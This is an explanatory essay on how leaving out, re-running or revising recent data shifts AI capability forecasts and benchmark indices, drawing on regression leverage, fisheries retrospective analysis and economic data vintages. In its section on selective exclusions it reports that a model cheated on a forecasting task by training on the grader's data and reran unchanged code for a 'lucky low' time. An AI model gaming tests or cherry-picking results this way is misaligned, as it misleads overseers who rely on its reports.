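# How leaving out or re-running recent data changes AI forecasts and evaluation results

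## What it means to leave out or re-run recent data

Researchers forecast AI progress by fitting trend lines to past results, and they rate AI models by their test results. Both forecasts and ratings can change when someone drops, replaces or re-measures the newest results. Often the revision corrects a mistake, but sometimes an analyst has kept the results that fit a conclusion, perhaps without noticing.

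An observation is one unit of data in an analysis, such as a model's score, a single vote, one attempt at a task, or a figure for one year. An estimate is a number that an analyst works out from observations for something nobody can measure directly, such as how fast AI is improving. A trend is an estimate of change over time, usually a straight line through dated observations, and an extrapolation extends that line beyond the last observation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them. An evaluation run is one pass of a model through a benchmark or one of its tasks.

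A sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation with different data or assumptions to see how much the conclusion changes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) could not run the old model GPT-2 on their longer tasks, so they assumed it would score zero on each. Their results hardly changed when they removed those assumed scores.

Five operations change which recent data count:

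- Dropping an observation removes a whole data point, such as a model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had put its recent progress at 1.7 times the earlier rate, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got 1.9 because it counted new models that Anthropic had not yet released.
- Dropping test tasks changes the benchmark itself. OpenAI scored its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of infrastructure trouble, as the research group Epoch AI noted in a newsletter essay.
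- Moving the estimation window changes the stretch of time that the trend covers. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task AI can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three months when they used only models from 2024.
- Re-running a measurement produces a new result that may replace or join the first. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 again after finding a bug that had cut the amount of text the model could take in at once.
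- Replacing an old figure with a revised one needs no new test. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had affected its published figures, according to the change log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Sometimes we can easily calculate how much the missing problems could change a score. Suppose a model solved 70% of OpenAI's 477 problems. Its score on the full set would be between 67%, if it failed all 23 missing problems, and 71%, if it solved them all. That gap matters only when the models being compared are a few points apart, as they are in many comparisons.

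### How a time horizon is built

Percentage scores are hard to translate into what a model could do at work, and they stop changing once models solve nearly everything. Kwa and colleagues at METR therefore converted scores into human time. They assembled about 170 tasks, from one-second choices, such as picking the file that probably holds a password, to software jobs of around 30 hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and each task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or a researcher's estimate where there was no usable time. Each AI agent (a model plus the software that gives it tools) then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

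Next comes a curve. For each model the team fitted a logistic formula:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled human needs for the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which that chance is one half, since the bracket is zero when $t = h$.

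Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that study, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and its curve gave an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 15 minutes. With natural logarithms, those two figures imply a $\beta$ very close to 1, so the odds of success are approximately $h$ divided by $t$. At four hours, roughly four times the horizon, the odds are about one to four, a 20% chance.

Finally, the team estimated the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of $h$ against each model's release date. This gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

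A time-horizon forecast has two levels of observations. Attempts at tasks determine each model's horizon, and the trend line is fitted to those horizons, with one point per model. Dropping a model changes only the line, but dropping a task changes the points and tends to shift them all in the same direction, because the models attempted the same tasks. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than the horizon of any particular model.

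Evaluators also exclude and re-run data well before anyone fits a trend line. Under the procedure METR described in 2026, an evaluation takes six runs per task, about 1,000 in all. Staff restart runs when the infrastructure breaks, repair faulty tasks, and re-score runs in which reviewers find that the model cheated.

### How a capabilities index is built

A capabilities index uses nearly the same curve but doesn't need data on how long tasks take humans. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each AI model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty on the same scale. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles have ratings.

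The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, so only about a fifth of the possible pairings. Overlap fills the gaps. If one model took both an easy benchmark and a hard one, its two scores help to show how far apart the benchmarks lie, and so help to place models that took only one of them. The formula is

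$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope governs how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes. The first two rows below are Epoch AI's figures, and the last two follow from the formula.

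| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |

On ARC-AGI, a ten-point increase in capability around the middle raises the score by 47 percentage points, while an increase from 160 to 165 barely changes it. A benchmark is therefore almost no help in measuring the capability of a model that scores near the maximum.

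The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index combines 41 benchmarks, and a single calculation produces all the ratings together. New data can therefore change an old model's rating even when its own scores are unchanged, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains, so an ECI figure recorded earlier may be out of date.

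Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's published report on the model's testing), Anthropic described calculating the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI and ECI numbers are not comparable. The error bars come from a sensitivity analysis in which Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks.

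### Why recent data are different

The newest observations sit at the end of the record, which gives them leverage, meaning they can strongly affect a fitted line. They are also few. Anthropic fits its AECI trend only to models that advanced its own frontier, and acknowledges that this leaves a small number of points. METR cannot test every model, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. It may not measure a model until some time after release, so some recent results are missing because the models have not been tested yet.

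Recent data are also the most likely to change. Late reports and corrections affect most statistics, and AI testing has further problems. Epoch AI ran open models through the companies that host them and found that these companies served a new model, GLM-4.6, noticeably worse than established ones. Some returned errors or cut-off answers, which counted as failures in that experiment. Hosts usually fix such bugs over time, but evaluators want to test a new model immediately, so its first score may well be too low.

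A harder problem is that the newest models are becoming too capable for the tests to measure well. A METR note on the limits of its measure puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In May 2026, METR added a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on its task suite. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

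The AECI has the same weakness. Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.1 at 161.98, with an interval from 158.20 to 169.00, which extends nearly twice as far above the estimate as below it. The flattening in the table above would produce this asymmetry, because a near-perfect score rules out low capability much better than it rules out very high capability. New benchmarks have the reverse problem. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because so few models have scored well on them yet.

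Outsiders may not be able to check the latest figures. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Finally, the analyst has usually seen the recent data before choosing a method. Many analyses may be defensible, and the data can influence which one the analyst chooses, a problem statisticians call forking paths. Kwa and colleagues began with models from 2023 and 2024. They saw the doubling time halve when they dropped the two 2023 models, and judged that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust. So they wrote 66 very short tasks, on which even GPT-2 could score, and extended the record back to 2019. This was a sensible fix, but they chose it after seeing the recent results. As a partial safeguard, they wrote all the new tasks before seeing any AI system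 attempt them.

### When an exclusion is selective

Analysts can have good reasons to leave data out. If a bug makes a task impossible, a model will fail it regardless of ability. If a question is contaminated, meaning that the answer was in the model's training data or can be found on the web, a correct response may show only that the model recalled the answer or looked it up. And if a yearly count stops in June, it will look like a sharp drop next to full-year counts.

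An exclusion is selective when the choice to leave data out depends, knowingly or not, on what the data show. The test is whether the researchers would have applied the same rule if the result had gone the other way.

Anthropic's handling of cheating in the Mythos Preview tests was mostly sound. In a forecasting task, the model found the data that the grader would use and trained on them, which made the score worthless. Anthropic excluded every trial with this kind of problem, and its automated check covered all transcripts, regardless of score. However, human reviewers also validated the trials with the maximum scores, and suspiciously low scores may not have received the same scrutiny. The extra review is defensible because cheating inflates scores, but if it changes the final figure at all, it lowers it.

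A rule for excluding data can be acceptable even if it depends on the scores. Epoch AI includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. The rule is the same for every model, and nobody invokes it because a particular rating looks wrong. It can still affect some models more than others. A very strong new model that scores above 90% on the older benchmarks could fail to qualify until someone runs it on harder ones.

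For re-runs, too, the question is whether the decision depended on the result. Anthropic's bug was a reason to test Opus 4.6 again whichever way the scores moved. The Mythos Preview system card describes the model itself doing the opposite. Asked to speed up a piece of code, Mythos Preview finished optimising and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes put the stable median at about 7.58. Its reasoning included the line "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low." The recorded time was about two standard deviations below the typical time. If the noise follows a bell curve, 160 repeats of unchanged code should produce three or four results that low by chance. Mythos Preview ran the code again after a slow time and recorded a fast one, so its rule plainly depended on the result.

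Analysts rarely leave such candid notes, so an outsider usually has to judge what they would have done had the result been different. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind". That standard is reasonable, but readers cannot tell from it whether METR waits longer to publish a surprising estimate than an expected one.

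## Why the newest points sway a fitted trend, and how to test for it

Most trend lines come from least squares, a method that picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Raising a point in the middle of the record lifts the whole line a little, while raising one at either end also tilts the line, and a forecast carries that change in slope forward. The newest point is always at the end where the forecast starts.

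### What one point does to the line

Suppose there are $n$ observations, with values $y_j$ at times $t_j$. Write $\bar t$ for the average of the times, and $S=\sum_j (t_j-\bar t)^2$ for the sum of squared time deviations, which is large when the observations cover a long period. The least-squares slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum_j (t_j-\bar t)\,y_j}{S}$$

Raising one value, at time $t$, by an amount $d$ therefore changes the slope by $(t-\bar t)\,d/S$. It also raises the average height of the line by $d/n$. At time $t$ itself, these two effects together lift the line by $h$ times $d$, where

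$$h = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{S}$$

This $h$ is the point's leverage. When the point deviates from the trend, the fitted line at that date shifts by $h$ times the deviation. Leverage depends only on the dates, so an analyst can calculate it before seeing any scores.

To see what removing a point does, start with the line fitted without it, and let $d$ now be the point's height above that line. A new point exactly on the line would leave the line where it was. Adding the real point is therefore equivalent to adding one on the line and then raising it by $d$. The line follows it up by $hd$, which leaves a residual (the remaining distance between the point and the new line) of $e=(1-h)d$. Replacing $d$ with $e/(1-h)$ gives the change in slope from including the point:

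$$\Delta b = \frac{(t-\bar t)\,e}{S\,(1-h)}$$

Removing the point reverses the change. The formula needs only the full fit, so an analyst can check every point without refitting. It also separates leverage from influence. A recent model that falls exactly on the trend has high leverage but no influence, because its residual is zero.

Suppose eight AI models arrive one per quarter, at quarters 0 to 7, and we measure their ability on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so that one unit is a doubling. Ability rises by 1 unit a quarter, except that the last model is 1 unit above the line, which makes it twice as able as the trend implied. The average time is 3.5 and $S$ is 42, so the last model's leverage is $1/8 + 3.5^2/42$, or 0.42.

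Including that model raises the slope from 1 to 1.083 doublings per quarter, which shortens the doubling time only from 3 months to about 2.8. But the forecast for quarter 11, a year after the last model, rises by 0.75 doublings, a factor of 1.68. The higher average accounts for 0.125 of the 0.75 and the steeper slope for the other 0.625.

The table shows what happens when a different model is the odd one out, always by the same amount.

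| Quarter of the model that lies 1 above the line | Leverage | Change in slope | Change in forecast for quarter 11, in doublings | Forecast ability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | −0.083 | −0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.036 | −0.14 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.13 | +0.012 | +0.21 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 0.27 | +0.060 | +0.57 | 1.49 |
| 7 | 0.42 | +0.083 | +0.75 | 1.68 |

A surprise in quarter 7 changes the forecast three and a half times as much as the same surprise in quarter 4. The oldest model has as much leverage as the newest, but in the opposite direction, so overrating it makes progress look slower. Kwa and colleagues were therefore right to check whether their assumed scores for GPT-2, the oldest model in their record, affected the trend.

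A point's distance from the fitted line is a poor guide to its influence. In this example, the last model's residual is only 0.58 because the line has moved towards it. A model with the same deviation at quarter 4 would have a residual of 0.87, so it would look like the bigger outlier on a chart even though it would change the forecast far less.

The newest point sways a fitted trend more when the record is short. With evenly spaced points, the last one has a leverage of 0.19 in a record of twenty, 0.42 in a record of eight and 0.70 in a record of four.

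None of this is a reason to delete an influential point. The last model may be the most informative one in the record.

Deleting points one at a time can also miss the combined effect of two points. Suppose the last two models both lie 1 above the old line. Together they raise the slope by 0.143, but deleting only the final one lowers it by 0.036 because the other still raises the line. An analyst who stopped there would call the trend robust. The analyst could instead search for the small group of points whose removal changes the result most, or more simply keep deleting points from the end, as Epoch AI and Anthropic did when checking whether AI progress had sped up.

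### Retrospective analysis and Mohn's rho

Fisheries scientists routinely delete data from the end of a series. They set catch quotas using a stock assessment, a statistical model that estimates from catches and surveys how many fish there were each year. Quotas depend on the newest estimate, but each new year of data also changes the estimates for earlier years. Sometimes these revisions keep going in the same direction, for example when each assessment gives lower estimates for past years than the one before. Fisheries scientists call this a retrospective pattern.

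The test for it, retrospective analysis, goes as follows:

1. Fit the model to all the data, up to the final year $Y$.
2. Remove the last year of data, refit the model, and note its estimate for the year that is now the last.
3. Repeat, removing one more year each time. Each removal is a "peel", and working groups of the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea typically use five.
4. Compare each of these estimates with the full-data estimate for the same year.

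Mohn's rho summarises the drift as an average relative difference. In the notation of Breivik, Aldrin and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting significant retrospective patterns in state space fish stock assessment*, with $k$ for the number of peels, it is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{y=Y-k}^{Y-1}\frac{\hat X_{y|y}-\hat X_{y|Y}}{\hat X_{y|Y}}$$

Here $\hat X_{y|y}$ is the estimate for year $y$ from data up to that year, and $\hat X_{y|Y}$ is the estimate for the same year from all the data. A rho of 0.2 means that the first estimate for each year was on average 20% higher than the current one. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in this average, so rho mainly measures consistent error in one direction. A positive rho for the spawning stock (the total weight of fish old enough to breed) is dangerous because it implies that quotas have been too high.

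By the usual thresholds, a rho indicates an undesirable pattern if it falls outside −0.15 to 0.20 for longer-lived species, or −0.22 to 0.30 for shorter-lived ones. *A cookbook for using model diagnostics in integrated stock assessments* (Carvalho, Winker and colleagues, 2021) gives these ranges, which come from *Looking in the rear-view mirror* (Whitten, Muradian and colleagues, 2014), a simulation study that other fisheries papers cite as Hurtado-Ferro et al. (2015).

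The same simulations showed why these are only rules of thumb. Whitten and colleagues got non-zero values of rho even from models that had nothing wrong with them, although the values tended to be smaller. Rho was also unrelated to the size or direction of the error in the final year's biomass, the number managers most want to correct. In a master's thesis, Rajakaruna (2003) found that with realistic errors in the input data, a one-way drift was quite likely to appear by chance.

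Breivik and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed range with one calculated for each assessment. They fitted the model to the data from before the peeled years and used it to simulate 1,000 possible versions of those years. They then refitted the model to each version and calculated rho. If the real rho falls outside the middle 95% of the simulated values, the new data are hard to reconcile with the old model. This range can be wider or narrower than the rule of thumb, depending on the data and the model's complexity. They also introduced faults into the simulated years, such as a tripled death rate or under-reported catches. Rho helped detect faults that push estimates in one direction, but not faults in how variable the data were or how errors were correlated.

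Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is sound. In *Good practices, trade-offs, and precautions for model diagnostics in integrated stock assessments*, Kapur, Ducharme-Barth and colleagues fitted faulty models to simulated fish populations whose true state they knew. Surprisingly many of the faulty models passed some of the standard tests. But nearly every model that failed several tests was faulty, so multiple failures are informative.

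Even a genuine pattern isn't enough to identify its cause. *A closed-loop simulation framework and indicator approach* (Huynh, Legault and colleagues, 2022) nearly removed the pattern for Gulf of Maine cod in three ways: by assuming that boats had reported only 44% of their catch since 2009, by assuming that the natural death rate had more than doubled, and by combining milder versions of both. Each explanation brought rho below 0.15, and the choice between them can change the recommended amount of fishing.

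Rho is calculated as if the current assessment were the truth, but next year that assessment will be one of the peels. Marking the newest estimate down by 20% therefore may not correct it, though the adjustment may still be worthwhile as a precaution. In simulations of the cod fishery, Huynh and colleagues found that lowering catches according to rho protected the stock better than averaging the advice of two models. For pollock, both approaches protected the stock, but boats caught fewer fish than they could have.

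In the eight-model example, the test's result depends heavily on which quantity is peeled. With the same data and the same five peels, rho is −0.11 for the fitted ability in the newest quarter, well inside the fisheries range, but −0.41 for the forecast of quarter 11, far outside it. The jump in the last observation has had little effect on the fitted values for earlier quarters, but it affects the whole forecast. Someone who wants to know whether a forecast is stable should peel the forecast itself, and shouldn't expect the fisheries thresholds to apply.

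### Testing old forecasts against what happened

Retrospective analysis compares earlier estimates with later ones, so it can miss an error they all share. Rolling-origin evaluation, also called walk-forward evaluation, compares forecasts with observations. The analyst picks a past date, fits the trend using only the data up to that date, forecasts the next observation and records the error. The analyst then moves the date forward one step and repeats the process.

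A recursive scheme keeps all the old data as new observations arrive, so the estimation window grows. A rolling scheme drops the oldest observation each time it adds a new one, which keeps the window at a constant length. If the rolling scheme forecasts better, that is some evidence that the oldest data no longer help.

The errors mean little without a baseline. Carvalho and colleagues recommend the mean absolute scaled error, which divides the average size of the forecast errors by the average error of a naive forecast:

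$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_t |\tilde y_t - y_t|}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_t |y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

Here $y_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $\tilde y_t$ is the forecast of it made from data up to the previous step, and $m$ is the number of forecasts. The naive forecast is that nothing will change. A score above 1 means the model did worse than the naive forecast, and a score of 0.5 means its errors were half as large.

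A naive forecast that nothing will change is a sensible baseline for a fish survey, but a very weak one for AI. In the eight-model example, if forecasting starts once three models are available, the trend line predicts the next four models exactly and misses the last by 1. The naive forecast misses by 1 four times and then by 2. The trend's MASE is therefore 0.17, which is an excellent score even though the trend failed on the only observation in dispute. A fairer baseline would be another trend, such as a line fitted to older data or to a different window.

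Only one of the five forecasts in the example tests whether the trend still holds at the end of the record, and no scoring rule can change that. Rolling-origin evaluation measures how well a method would have worked over the whole record, most of which predates any recent change.

### Data vintages and the output gap

A back-test can also make a method look more accurate than it is by using data that nobody had at the time of the forecast. Economists deal with this by keeping vintages, copies of a data series as it stood on each past date.

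Their best-known use concerns the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and its trend level. Policymakers use the gap to judge whether the economy needs stimulus or restraint, so they need an estimate for the current quarter, which is the last point in the data. In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2001; journal version 2002), Orphanides and van Norden tested how good such estimates are. They applied eight methods of estimating the trend to US output data as it was available in each quarter from 1965 to 1997.

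For each method, they calculated the gap in several ways. The real-time estimate uses only the data available in the quarter being estimated. The final estimate uses the data as they stood in early 2000. The quasi-real estimate uses the revised figures from 2000 but stops at the quarter being estimated. The real-time and quasi-real estimates cover the same period, so they differ only because of revisions to the published figures. The rest of the difference between the real-time and final estimates comes from having later observations.

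The revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves. For five of the eight methods, the real-time and final estimates had opposite signs more than 40% of the time, so policymakers could hardly have told whether the economy was above or below its trend. In the 1975 recession, for example, a straight-line trend fitted in real time showed output far below normal. When the line was refitted with later data, output in 1975 appeared close to normal, because growth had slowed and the later data pulled the whole line down.

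Orphanides and van Norden found that most of the error came from estimating a trend at the end of a sample. Revised figures also mattered, but more accurate initial data would not have solved the problem. More elaborate models that added inflation data didn't help either, because they had more parameters to estimate, and the extra uncertainty offset whatever the data contributed. The Federal Reserve staff's own estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s had revisions of a similar size, so the problem was not limited to mechanical methods.

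*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* reasonably objects that critics had mostly judged point estimates. If the final figure lies within the range given with the real-time estimate, the estimate still contained useful information. This argument holds only if the stated range is accurate, and the evidence on that is mixed. For two of the four models that produced confidence intervals, Orphanides and van Norden found revisions no larger than the intervals implied. But those intervals included zero in virtually every quarter, so they rarely showed whether the economy was in a boom or a slump. For the other two models, the revisions were larger than the intervals implied.

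Using vintages also changes which methods seem to work. Orphanides and van Norden's follow-up, *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, found that many output gaps calculated in hindsight appeared quite useful for predicting inflation, but the real-time versions of the same measures did much worse.

AI forecasts need the same care, since Epoch AI's ratings of old models change as new scores arrive. A back-test of a 2024 forecast should use the ratings as published in 2024, which is possible only if someone saved them. With saved copies, an analyst could also repeat the quasi-real calculation to find out how much of a change in the forecast comes from corrected scores and how much from new models.

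### How much old data to keep

An analyst also chooses where the estimation window starts. If the four oldest of the eight models are dropped, the newest model becomes one of four points instead of one of eight, and the fitted slope rises from 1.083 to 1.3. The forecast for quarter 11 more than doubles. Dropping only the newest model would have cut the original forecast by a factor of 1.68, so dropping the old models has the larger effect, even though all four lay exactly on the original trend.

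Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that fitting a trend only to data from after a change in the underlying process often makes forecasts less accurate than also including some earlier data, even if the analyst knows exactly when the change happened. Analysts still have a good reason to discard old data, because the process may have changed. For example, if a new training method doubled the pace of progress in 2024, results from 2020 would reflect the old pace.

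A simple case shows why. Suppose a quantity varies around a steady level with variance $\sigma^2$, and at some point the level shifts by $\delta$. An analyst has $v_1$ observations from before the shift and $v_2$ from after it, and forecasts the next value by averaging them all. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + \left(\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\right)^2\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{v_1+v_2}$$

The first term, $\sigma^2$, is the unavoidable noise in the next value itself. The middle term is the squared bias from using outdated data, and it grows with $v_1$. The last term is the error from averaging a limited number of noisy observations, and it shrinks as $v_1$ grows.

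Suppose the noise variance is 1 and there are four observations since the level shifted. Using only those four adds 0.25 to the unavoidable error. If the level shifted by 0.5, including four older observations reduces the addition to 0.19, so the older data help even though they are slightly wrong. If the level shifted by 1, including the same four raises the addition to 0.375. Including just one older observation would still help very slightly, reducing the addition from 0.25 to 0.24.

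Pesaran and Timmermann proved a more general version for regression models under simplifying assumptions. The best window includes a larger share of data from before a change when the change is small, when the data become noisier after it, and when few observations have arrived since. If AI progress has sped up, then the more recent the change, the fewer points describe the new trend and the stronger the case for keeping some older ones. A big enough change still justifies dropping the old data, because the bias from keeping them grows with the square of the shift.

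In practice nobody knows the date or the size of the change. The paper considers several ways of coping:

- Estimate the date of the change, then use only later data.
- Try many starting dates, and keep the one that would have forecast the most recent observations best.
- Forecast from many starting dates and average the forecasts, with no attempt to date the change.

No method was best in all of the paper's simulations. When nothing had changed, using all the data was best. After a large change, estimating its date and discarding earlier data worked well, because large changes are easy to find. After small changes, it was often better to average without estimating a date. A method that calculated the theoretically ideal balance between bias and noise generally did slightly worse than discarding the old data, because it relied on poor estimates of the date and size of the change.

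Changes late in a series are particularly hard to date. When a large change occurred at observation 75 of 100, the standard method placed it at about observation 62 on average. Trends for frontier AI models are usually fitted to far fewer than 100 points, so an estimate of when progress sped up should have wide error bars.

### When an analyst can try many windows

Researchers who are unsure which window is best will naturally try several, which creates a new problem. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) listed the windows that economists had used to test exchange-rate forecasts. In monthly data alone, they ranged from 93 to 216 observations, and studies commonly reported results for only one window.

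A reader can't tell how the researchers chose that window. If they tried many and reported the most favourable one, the usual significance test is too lenient. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. Overlapping windows share data, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%. If they picked one window arbitrarily, the test may miss a model that forecasts well over only part of the period.

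Rossi and Inoue make the search for a window part of the test. An analyst compares two forecasting models using every window size from 15% to 85% of the sample and calculates a test statistic for each. The analyst then compares either the largest statistic or the average with a threshold calculated for that procedure. The threshold for the largest allows for the best of many results looking impressive by luck. The test shows whether there is evidence of forecasting ability after adjusting for the freedom to choose a window, but it doesn't identify the right window.

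Evidence for a finding can become stronger after correcting for the search over window lengths. When Rossi and Inoue applied such a correction to exchange-rate models, the evidence that the models could beat a simple benchmark became much stronger. In several cases the improvement appeared with short windows, which would make sense if the relationships between the variables kept changing.

A trend in AI ability rarely has enough observations for this formal test, but an analyst can apply the same principle by showing the forecast for every reasonable starting date. Readers can then see whether the forecast from the chosen date is typical.

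### A fluke or a real turn

These tests measure how much a conclusion depends on recent data, but not whether those data are misleading. If removing the newest model greatly changes a forecast, that model may be a fluke or the first sign of a change that the older models could not have shown.

Comparing the miss with the usual scatter helps a little. Suppose models normally scatter around the eight-model trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The line fitted to the first seven has its own error, so the eighth model's miss should have a standard deviation of about 0.65 doublings. If the errors follow a bell curve, a miss of at least one doubling in either direction would happen about one time in eight. If the usual scatter were only 0.2 doublings, the same miss would be nearly four standard deviations, and chance would be a poor explanation.

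Even if chance is ruled out, the jump has several possible explanations. The last model might be a one-off, perhaps because it suits the test unusually well. The next model should then return to the old line, at 8, and ability in quarter 11 should be 11. The jump might instead be permanent, with progress continuing at the old rate from a higher level, which implies 9 for the next model and 12 for quarter 11. Or progress might have doubled in speed after quarter 6, which implies 10 and then 16. All these explanations fit the eight observations perfectly, but their forecasts for quarter 11 differ by up to five doublings, a factor of 32. The least-squares forecast of 11.75 matches none of them.

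The next few models would distinguish between the three accounts if their measurements were precise enough. In quarter 8 the accounts are only two doublings apart, from 8 to 10, while METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 spans about three and a half doublings. Part of that uncertainty is shared between models and cancels when we compare them, but one more model might well be consistent with all three accounts.

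## How the choice of period changes the time-horizon forecast

METR's time horizons show how much a forecast can depend on the year the data starts. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their seven-month doubling trend and expected AI to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

Kwa and colleagues argued that their broad conclusion would survive even a tenfold error in the measurements. Such an error equals 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling it moves the date when AI reaches a one-month horizon by about two years. The choice of period moves that date further. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes, which is 7.4 doublings short of a working month. Those doublings would take until mid-2029 at seven months each, but only until about the start of 2027 at three months each, the rate Kwa and colleagues got from 2024 models alone.

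### Doubling times by starting year

In January 2026 METR published new estimates using a larger set of tasks. The table gives its doubling times for each starting year, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models released since | Doubling time on the original tasks | Doubling time on the January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
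| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The starting year affects the estimated doubling time more than the change of tasks did. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 34 days. On the new tasks, moving the start from 2019 to 2023 shortens it by 65 days, and moving the start to 2024 shortens it by another 42.

Leverage helps to explain why the new tasks changed the recent trends but not the long one. On the new tasks, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions from 2023 fell by 35% and 57%. Those models are at the start of a record that begins in 2023, so lowering their horizons makes the trend line steeper. In the full record they are near the middle, where lowering them hardly changes the slope. The earliest models in the full record are GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and METR carried over their old estimates.

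The evidence for a speed-up has also grown stronger. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues left out their very short tasks and found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the longer trend. By January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 was a third shorter than the long-run doubling time.

METR calculated the intervals by resampling tasks and runs, so they don't account for uncertainty about which period to use. On the January 2026 tasks, the interval for the trend since 2023 excludes the long-run doubling time of 196 days. The trend since 2024, which should be the least certain of the three, has no published interval.

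In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days) and the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours. That rate doesn't belong in the table because METR had changed the tasks again, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

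### From 27 hours to a working month

If the doubling time is $T$ days, the wait for a horizon of 167 hours is

$$T\,\log_2\frac{167}{27} = 2.63\,T$$

The next table applies this to all four rates, counting from 20 November 2026, when METR published the 27-hour figure.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Days to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 3.6 times | 517 | April 2028 |
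| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9 times | 344 | October 2027 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17 times | 233 | July 2027 |
| 110 days (November 2026 update) | 10 times | 288 | September 2027 |

This calculation shows how much the choice of period matters, but it is not a forecast, since it combines a starting level from one set of tasks with growth rates from others. The slowest and fastest rates give dates 284 days apart, and the gap grows in proportion to the number of doublings. For a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the dates would be 670 days apart.

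All four dates also fall before late 2028, the start of the range that Kwa and colleagues gave. Even the long-run rate gives an early date, because the forecast starts from 27 hours, which is already well above where a seven-month trend would have been by now. A forecast that takes its slope from the whole record but starts from the newest model therefore still depends on recent data.

### The case for each period

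Errors in individual models' time horizons affect the trend less when the data cover a long period. For example, METR (2026) explains that the slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

A rough calculation using only the first and last models shows how the starting point affects the doubling time. The time horizon rose from 3 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is 12.6 doublings at 196 days each. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were half or twice the estimate, the doubling time would be 213 or 181 days. Starting instead from GPT-4o, at 5 minutes in May 2024, gives 6 doublings at 93 days each, and the same errors would change that to 112 or 80 days. METR's remark about GPT-2 is a little generous, since a GPT-2 horizon of half a second would reduce the long-run doubling time to 163 days by this method,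 though a line fitted to all the models would change less.

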